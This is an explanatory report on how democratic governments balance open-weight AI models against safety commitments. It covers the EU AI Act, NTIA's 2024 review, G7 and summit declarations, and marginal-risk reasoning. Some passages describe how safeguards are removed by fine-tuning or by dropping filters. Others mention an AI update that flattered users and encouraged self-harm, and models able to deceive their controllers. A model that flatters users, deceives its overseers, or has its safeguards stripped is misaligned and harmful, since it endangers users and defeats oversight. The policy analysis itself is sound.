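# How democratic governments reconcile open AI development with safety commitments

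## Open models, safety commitments and the governments concerned

Many democratic governments want artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download, study and adapt, but have also promised to keep dangerous AI capabilities under control. A safety commitment is a promise by a government or developer to test for, report or limit serious risks from AI, whether or not it is legally enforceable. Between 2023 and 2026 the United States, the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea, India and others made such commitments while also promoting open models. Most ways of keeping a safety commitment depend on the developer controlling the model, and the developer gives up that control by publishing it. Publication also helps safety, mainly because outsiders can then examine the model and run it on their own machines.

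### Weights, and what a developer can publish

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. The program turns a question into numbers, combines these with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result into an answer. A computer sets the weights during training, adjusting them repeatedly as the model processes an enormous amount of text and other examples, until the outputs are close to what the developer wants.

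A model's weights contain whatever it has learned, so anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help or train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Fine-tuning takes far less money, computing power and skill, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in a 2024 report on open weights.

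A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can monitor what users send and receive, change the model or switch it off. An open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows them to do afterwards. Some developers take a middle course by letting customers fine-tune a model through an online service without seeing the weights, or by giving the weights only to researchers they have vetted.

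Most downloadable AI models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama does not qualify because its licence is restrictive and Meta keeps the training code private. This matters for safety because outsiders can use the weights to study how a model behaves, but they need the training data or a good description of it to find out what the model learned from.

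### How publication strains a safety commitment

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who the customers are, and close the accounts of those who abuse the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to these safeguards after the weights are public. The filters are separate programs, so a user can leave them off. Refusal behavior is in the weights, but fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove it. Thousands of altered text models with their safeguards disabled already circulate, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

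"Jailbreaks", requests worded so that a model answers when it should refuse, work on closed models as well as open ones. But the developer of a closed model can withdraw a faulty version, which the developer of an open model cannot do once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

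A website that hosts models can take one down, which stops many casual misusers but doesn't remove copies on private disks. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that could take it down. Developers cannot reverse an open release, though they can always open a closed model later.

A developer cannot see who runs a published model or for what purpose, trace an attack back to a user, or make anyone install a correction. In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations pointed to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. The person running a model can also remove labels that mark text or images as AI-generated.

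In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) found that many existing safety procedures for frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. This concession carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes frontier open-weight models itself.

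In practice, the problem is less serious for the largest models than it first appears, at least for now. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so the danger comes mostly from well-resourced groups. NTIA observed that users of large models tend to rent space in commercial data centres, where a legal order can still reach them. Such an order can't reach a small model running on a laptop.

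Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is one protection that still partly works after a model is published. Researchers have reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way, and in one case the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. Another team found its filter ineffective. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, because attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

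### How publication serves safety

Some research on a model's internal workings requires its weights, which an online service does not provide. After DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, independent researchers could do safety work on a model close to the frontier without asking a company's permission. They can also check a developer's claims and rehearse attacks with the same tools real attackers would have.

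Defenders benefit more immediately, because they can use open models to investigate attacks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of July 2026 describes how staff investigated a break-in at the company, which runs the main website for sharing models. They first sent the attackers' commands to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

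The third benefit is that no supplier can cut the user off. An organisation that holds the weights keeps its model if the developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or receives an order from its government. Governments care a great deal about this kind of independence, which they call AI sovereignty. It means a country can build, run and govern the AI it relies on without another state's permission. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* gives figures from one of the compilers of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of 40 national language-model projects that disclose how they build, 23 start at least partly from somebody else's open weights. The independence has limits. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argued that Chinese companies give their weights away to sell the cloud services and tools around them, and that users then become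 dependent on those instead.

Some of these benefits do not require full publication. A developer could provide much of the gain in scrutiny by letting vetted researchers or a state laboratory inspect the weights under contract. But users need their own copy to run a model privately and to keep it if relations with the supplier deteriorate. The case for publishing the most capable models therefore rests more on independence and defence than on transparency, although transparency gets most of the attention.

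The contested argument is that open models help defenders. In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released but held that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. The signatories added that concentrating AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good but doubted that wide access favours defence in general. Its example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Both parties have a financial interest, the signatories in cheap models to build on and Anthropic in closed models. Their positions are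 nonetheless compatible, since the Hugging Face case supports the letter on computer security but has no bearing on viruses.

### Marginal risk

Whether a model is safe to publish depends on what people can already get elsewhere. This idea is usually expressed as marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) defines as how much an open model increases the risk of misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow.

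If a company publishes a model that writes convincing scam emails, the marginal risk is small when closed services already write equally good ones for anybody who asks. The marginal risk is large if the model can find unknown flaws in banking software and write working attacks on them, and no service offers that to the public, because publication then gives people an ability they did not have. *AI openness*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommends that governments make this comparison with what is already available.

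Comparing open and closed models is difficult because a closed service may refuse to use an ability it has. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biological laboratory work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. That result alone does not show that release was safe, since filters and account checks restricted use of the closed model. Release is easier to justify because other open-weight models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, performed about as well, so the ability was already publicly available.

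NTIA defines a risk as marginal only if it is greater with public weights than without them, exceeds the risk from other technology and from lesser models, and adds to the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency also said that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

Judging each release only by how much it adds to existing risk can mislead, because small increases accumulate. The OECD compares this to the frog in slowly heating water. If a regulator approves every release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise the risk by up to 63%. The evidence also tends to arrive late, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

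The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap holds, safeguards on a closed model keep a capability from the public for some months, until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it.

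### The governments and where they meet

Model weights are ordinary files that can be copied across borders, so whoever uses them may well live in another country. One company may also publish, after little testing, a near equivalent of a model that another company thinks too dangerous to publish. A government that restricts only its own developers therefore gets limited protection.

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell the leading closed models, and to companies that publish weights. The EU sets rules for its 27 members through its AI Act, and one member, France, is home to Mistral, a leading open-weight developer. The United Kingdom has focused on testing, through the AI Security Institute. Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start work on a common code of conduct for developers. Canada has a safety institute and supports a domestic developer, Cohere. South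 Korea has passed a general AI law and pays companies to build national models with open weights. India wants models that work in its many languages. China is not party to most of these commitments, but most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, which has changed everyone else's options.

These governments meet in several places:

- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and produce declarations without legal force.
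- The G7 brings together seven large democracies and the EU, and in 2026 it agreed on shared terms for degrees of openness.
- The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, supplies definitions and economic studies, including a paper on the benefits of openness that it wrote for the G7.
- Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) includes both the United States and China, and in July 2026 its 21 economies endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research.
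- National AI testing institutes have a network of their own, in which specialists compare methods for evaluating models.

### Three meanings of "open"

Texts from these meetings use the word "open" for different things, and agreement on the word can hide disagreement about the policy.

"Open" sometimes means open weights, where anyone may hold a copy of the model's weights and nobody can recall them. Labels for these models vary. The G7 reserves the term "Open Weights" for those under an open-source licence and calls the others "Weights Available".

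"Open" can also describe markets and research. In May 2026, the G7 praised AI openness for fostering innovation and cooperation. It found benefits at every layer of AI, from physical infrastructure to business applications, and left the risks for future work. A country can have much of this kind of openness without any open-weight models if its firms compete, its scientists publish and its customers can buy from abroad.

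A third use of the word refers to allies' access to closed models. A government may want the strongest model available for a few purposes, such as defending its networks, even if open models are good enough for everything else. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held in June 2026, describes a possible bargain in which the United States would assure such access in return for safety and security commitments. The weights would stay secret, so the developer could keep monitoring use, and a safety commitment would be much easier to keep than with a published model. But the access would last only as long as the supplier and its government allowed it. Washington had just blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, and according to the memo, the main reaction abroad was alarm that the United States held a "kill switch".

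## 2023 to 2024: the first safety declarations and the European exemption for open models

In the autumn of 2023, governments made their first joint promises about frontier AI, at Bletchley Park and in the G7, without deciding what those promises meant for developers that publish their model weights. The EU had to decide this for the AI Act, the binding law it was then finishing. The Act exempted open-source models from some documentation requirements but applied the full safety duties to the most capable models, whether open or closed.

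### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, and the EU endorsed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 1 and 2 November 2023. They agreed that developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. They also encouraged developers to disclose how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The signatories worried most about deliberate misuse and loss of human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be catastrophic. The declaration was not binding, and each government kept the right to regulate in its own way.

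The declaration does not mention open source or weights, although the delegates discussed them. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight topics that participants intended to revisit at later summits. One was the debate about open-source models, which might pose particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including about safety techniques.

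The summit's firmest result was an agreement among a group of governments and companies that state bodies would test the next generation of models before release. Open-weight developers can keep this commitment as fully as any others, because the tests happen before they release the weights. Some participants also suggested presuming certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, but this was not adopted. Such a rule would matter most for open models, because nobody can recall their weights after release.

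### The Hiroshima code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, named after the city where Japan hosted the group's leaders in 2023, consists of eleven voluntary actions and is far more detailed than the Bletchley text. Ministers endorsed it on 1 December 2023 as part of a larger package. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) describes that package as the first on AI that the group's democratic leaders agreed on.

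An open-weight developer can easily carry out several of the actions. Before release, it can test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hack, or copy itself, and it can bring in outside testers. It can also publish a report on what the model does well, where it fails and what the tests found. Other actions are harder to carry out. The G7 wants developers to watch for and respond to misuse after deployment, which the developer of a downloaded model mostly can't do. It also wants watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated content "where technically feasible", but a user who runs the model privately can often remove them.

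The code mentions model weights only under security. Developers should store them in a secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risk of theft and of "unsanctioned release". That phrase and a reference to "unreleased" weights in the same passage evidently allow for developers who choose to publish theirs, but the code gives no guidance on when they should. The nearest thing to a limit is a general statement that nobody should develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. A government could read that as a reason not to publish a dangerous model, but the code sets no threshold for a substantial risk.

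The G7 also promised to develop ways of monitoring whether companies follow the code. The OECD launched a reporting framework for this purpose in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they carry out the code's actions, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Outsiders can then compare an open-weight developer's stated practice with a closed developer's, but the framework gives nobody the power to object to a release.

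### Three governments against binding rules

While the G7 was finishing its code, the EU was negotiating over "foundation models", large models trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for them. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper in November 2023. Two developers of such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been pressing for lighter regulation.

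The governments of Italy, France and Germany argued in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the G7's Hiroshima principles. A Reuters report carried by Euronews, *EU AI Act* (2023), described the proposal as voluntary commitments that would still bind AI providers large and small.

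The only compulsory part was a "model card" for each foundation model, a document covering details such as its size, intended use, limitations, and the results of bias studies and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, and the EU would consider them only if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to fix the problem. The three governments also rejected a two-tier system with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

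Their paper defended European developers in general and does not mention open models, so the later exemption for open-source models can't simply be attributed to it. But it did put the whole compromise at risk. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the position a U-turn and reported that a graduated system, the most likely middle ground, seemed to be receding. At the end of the month, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure.

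The three governments lost on the main points. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, took effect in stages from 1 August 2024 and set binding duties in two tiers, backed by fines. The Act kept part of the governments' idea by letting developers follow a code of practice to show that they meet these legal duties.

### What an open-source model escapes

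The Act's rules apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties fall on the "provider", usually the developer, once it offers the model in the EU, even free of charge. Uploading weights to a public site counts as offering the model, and the developer who uploads them, rather than the site, is the provider.

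The law, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 53* page (current to 27 July 2026), gives providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how they tested the model and the results. They must tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

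A provider is exempt from the documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A provider outside the EU that meets these conditions also does not have to appoint a representative there. Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content because, according to the Commission's guidelines, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on or whether the developer respected copyright.

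None of these exemptions apply to a model with "systemic risk", a legal category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on.

| Duty | Other models, including open-weight models with restrictive licences | Free and open-source models | Systemic-risk models, open or closed |
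|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

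The exemption is narrower than the arguments about it suggest. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require any developer to reduce dangerous capabilities, so the exemption doesn't excuse open models from that duty. It does mean that authorities aren't guaranteed a record of the developer's tests. In this respect, the Act is more lenient on smaller open models than the proposal from France, Germany and Italy, under which model cards would have included red-teaming results for every foundation model.

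For open models above the systemic-risk threshold, the difficulty is meeting the duties that continue after release. The guidelines call for providers to assess and mitigate risk throughout a model's life, including while people use it. A provider that has published the weights can still test its own copy, collect reports from outsiders and issue a safer version, but it can't monitor private use or replace the copies people already have. The Act doesn't forbid publishing a systemic-risk model, but the provider has to show that the risks are under control without relying on measures it gives up by publishing.

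### What counts as open source in the EU

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence qualifies only if anyone can obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so even a small Llama model does not qualify for the exemption, although its weights are public.

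The Commission also looks at how the provider makes money. A provider loses the exemption if it offers the model free to academics but charges businesses, or hosts it only on its own website with advertisements. Demanding users' personal data generally counts as payment too, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security.

The Commission treats safety restrictions more generously. A provider may verify who its users are if it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The licence may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's definition, the best known, does not allow such limits on use. The Commission also asks only for a summary of the training content, while the Initiative wants a detailed account.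 A model can therefore be open source under EU law without meeting the Initiative's definition.

A licence term is a weak safeguard. It gives the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks it and may deter a law-abiding user, but it won't stop someone who already intends to commit a crime.

Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider in their own right only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Few modifications currently do, as the Commission concedes. This protects small companies that adapt open models for ordinary purposes. It also means that someone who uses a tiny fraction of that computing power to remove a model's refusals will usually have no provider's duties, although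 the effect on safety may be large. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still identify the person and argue that the change significantly altered the systemic risk.

### The threshold, worked through

A model with systemic-risk status loses the exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can acquire this status by having high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, where an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

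A standard approximation for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how the weights should change.

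Apertus, a Swiss public model with open training data, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two thirds of the threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold and in line with the figure Meta reported.

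| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.63 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 times |

These figures cover only the main training run. The legal total also includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the law's preamble. Apertus would need over 50% more computing to cross the threshold, so the omission is unlikely to matter for it, but it could easily matter for a model at 9 × 10^24 operations.

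A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will do so. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the deadline can fall before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission holds that the underlying risk remains and that safeguards are part of how the provider must manage it. This makes good sense for open weights, since users can remove many safeguards.

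### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

Critics object that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor indicator of what it can do, and a worse one of whether it is dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek's near-frontier model R1, supports their objection. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which keeps the computing low. Its main training run was well below the threshold. By the formula, V3 took about half as much computing as Apertus, but it is much more capable.

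The problem grows over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can pass on abilities that took the first developer far more computing to create. The preamble's rule on artificial data may add some of that computing to the total, but a developer copying somebody else's model through its public service may not know how much computing the original took to train. A narrow model for designing proteins could also be dangerous at a modest size, and might not count as general-purpose.

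The Commission accepts much of this criticism. In its guidelines, it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". That comment concerns the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, but it applies equally to the higher one. The Commission defends using compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single figure. Lawmakers also made the higher threshold a presumption. The Commission can accept a provider's evidence that a model above it is not among the most advanced, and can designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act also requires the Commission to revise the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026.

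That reply works well for models the threshold catches by mistake, because a provider can contest the classification. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, especially open ones. If the Commission designates a closed model after release, the provider can still add filters, limit access or withdraw it, but for an open model the full duties begin after people have already downloaded copies. To avoid this, the Commission would have to learn about the capability before publication, and a provider has no duty to notify it of a model below the threshold.

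Some compute test is still useful because planned computing is one of the few things a regulator can learn about a model before it exists, and early notice matters more when a release cannot be reversed. The more promising fix would be to add pre-release capability tests for open models somewhat below the compute threshold. This would fit the preamble, which allows thresholds and tests to take account of how a provider will put a model on the market, although the current threshold does not.

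### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, eight days before the guidelines, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Following the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another adequate way of complying with the Act.

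The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the transparency chapter and the duties behind it. The copyright chapter does apply to them. Closed providers should forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, but open-source providers may warn users in the documentation instead, which avoids adding a restriction to the licence.

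The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and it addresses open weights. Safeguards must withstand attack, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and providers must consider their release plans when choosing them. One possible measure is to withhold the weights at first and widen access in stages. A signatory must protect the weights from theft until it publishes them. It is exempt from these security measures if its model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk, since stealing a weaker model gives the thief nothing new.

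The drafters thus treated publication as a decision that a company must justify through its risk assessment, without needing separate permission from a regulator. This gives the company a good deal of discretion over what level of risk is acceptable.

By August 2025 the code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of weights, refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed. Refusing to sign does not exempt a developer from the Act. The code therefore had the support of some open-weight developers, especially Mistral, but not of the companies whose open models were most used.

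### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission did not have full enforcement powers, including the power to fine, until 2 August 2026. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission said it would spend that year working with signatories and would not hold early gaps against them if they acted in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.1, two of the models that did most to start the debate over open models.

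The European Parliament and Council set the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission could fine the provider of an open model and make it take down the official download, but existing copies would keep working. Either step would have less effect on a developer with no business in Europe.

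It is debatable how far the duties apply before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. In its guidelines, however, the European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main training run, and it expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risk from then on. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The answer matters to open-weight developers because they lose full control of a model once they release it.

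In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to make it simpler to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as some in employment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the open-source exemption, the compute threshold or the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal force, and now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

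The amendment that affects open models most is a new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from its outright bans. The ban covers offering systems made to produce this material, including many of the altered image models in circulation. It also covers a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards.

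Lawmakers recognised that developers differ in how much control they keep. Those who run a service may have to follow up reports of misuse. When users get around the safeguards, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system, and the preamble gives open-source releases as an example. The rules are harder to apply to an open image model whose only protection is a separate filter. A user may need to change only one line of code to leave the filter out, and a court seems unlikely to call that a significant modification. Developers who want to publish such models in Europe will probably need to rely more on cleaning the training data and on training the model itself to refuse. The effects of both measures are part of the published weights, although a determined user can still undo the refusals.

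## 2024 to early 2025: the American decision to monitor open weights and not restrict them

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on what the government should do about powerful models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being. The administration followed the same approach in January 2025, when it put export controls on the weights of the strongest closed models but exempted published weights.

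### The evidence NTIA gathered

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model might qualify if it could help non-experts make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or deceive the people meant to control it. Models with safeguards were still included.

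NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), draws largely on these responses. The agency conceded that the order's minimum size left out many models. Many image generators, including those that people use to make child sexual abuse material, are far smaller. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was also too small for the definition, though it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

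NTIA then applied the marginal-risk test by assessing how much public weights added to each danger. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it found that no current model, open or closed, helped more than information already on the internet. Future models might, especially if they were trained on confidential data or became better at multi-step reasoning. Even then, an attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

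The evidence on hacking was less clear. NTIA thought that in the near term open models would probably help attackers most with phishing and similar deception, and noted that they could already download capable tools for free. It also lacked a good measure of benefits such as independent safety research and cheaper entry for small companies, and it declined to say whether open models did more good than harm overall.

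### Three options and a decision

NTIA considered three courses of action: restricting weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness.

The government could ban the publication of weights, control their export, or require a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns more about the risks. Such restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data from people who would misuse it, and deny rival states a free starting point for their own models. But they would shut out independent researchers and push investment towards more permissive countries, and foreign developers could still publish weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

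A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but NTIA objected that it would leave the government less able to anticipate dangers. Monitoring also had drawbacks. It needed money and expert staff, and companies might have to disclose sensitive information. If done badly, it could use up public funds without reducing the risks much.

NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence was not enough to show that restrictions were warranted or to rule them out in future. It added that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the question. The agency's summary, NTIA (2024), limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", so the advice covered only the models available in mid-2024.

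NTIA's monitoring plan called for more than passive observation. The agency wanted the government to do its own research, encourage audits of leading closed models, and require them where it had the authority. It also proposed criteria for deciding which open models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

### What would have triggered restrictions

The general test was whether the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. To apply it, officials would keep a list of specific risks. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each indicator and decide in advance how they might respond if a model crossed it.

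NTIA gave one example, the risk that AI lets more people build a weapon. The two indicators of this risk are how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. Officials could respond by restricting models (both open weights and access to closed models of the same class), restricting materials, or controlling the data that customers use to fine-tune closed models.

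| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
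| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

If a model enables someone with a relevant master's degree to make a weapon from supplies that a specialist dealer sells without legal checks, officials should consider restricting either that class of model or the supplies. If the model enables someone with only a bachelor's degree to make the weapon, restricting models is an option however hard the supplies are to get. Restricting models is never an option if making the weapon still takes a doctorate.

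This is a fairly low bar for at least considering restrictions. But NTIA offered the table only to illustrate the method and left the real thresholds to specialists in each field, so a developer about to publish a model in 2024 could not have learned from the report whether the model would cross one. NTIA mentioned export law and new legislation as possible routes for government action, but it did not examine in detail whether the government had the legal power to act if a model crossed a threshold.

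### Allies and the fear of a divided internet

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, the report's chapter on foreign policy, named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively supported open models. The agency argued that keeping American weights available would strengthen the United States' ties with them, and that together they could promote these models to developing countries that might otherwise use Chinese ones.

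NTIA also worried about a "splinter-net", in which a country that bans open weights has to block websites in countries that allow them, to stop its citizens from downloading the weights. It thought American policy could cause this whether it allowed publication or restricted it, since other governments' reactions were hard to predict. It also expected governments new to the subject to copy existing rules, which would give stricter jurisdictions more influence over international standards.

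The fear of fragmentation is therefore a better argument for governments to act together than for openness. NTIA accepted that any restriction on weights would work only if other countries agreed on its scope.

NTIA's reasoning about rivals pointed in the opposite direction. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to slow China's development of military AI, and a Chinese laboratory that downloads an American model can do without much of the computing power that those limits make scarce. OpenAI told NTIA that it had cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if they had been running the models on their own hardware. NTIA replied that the case also suggested adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available.

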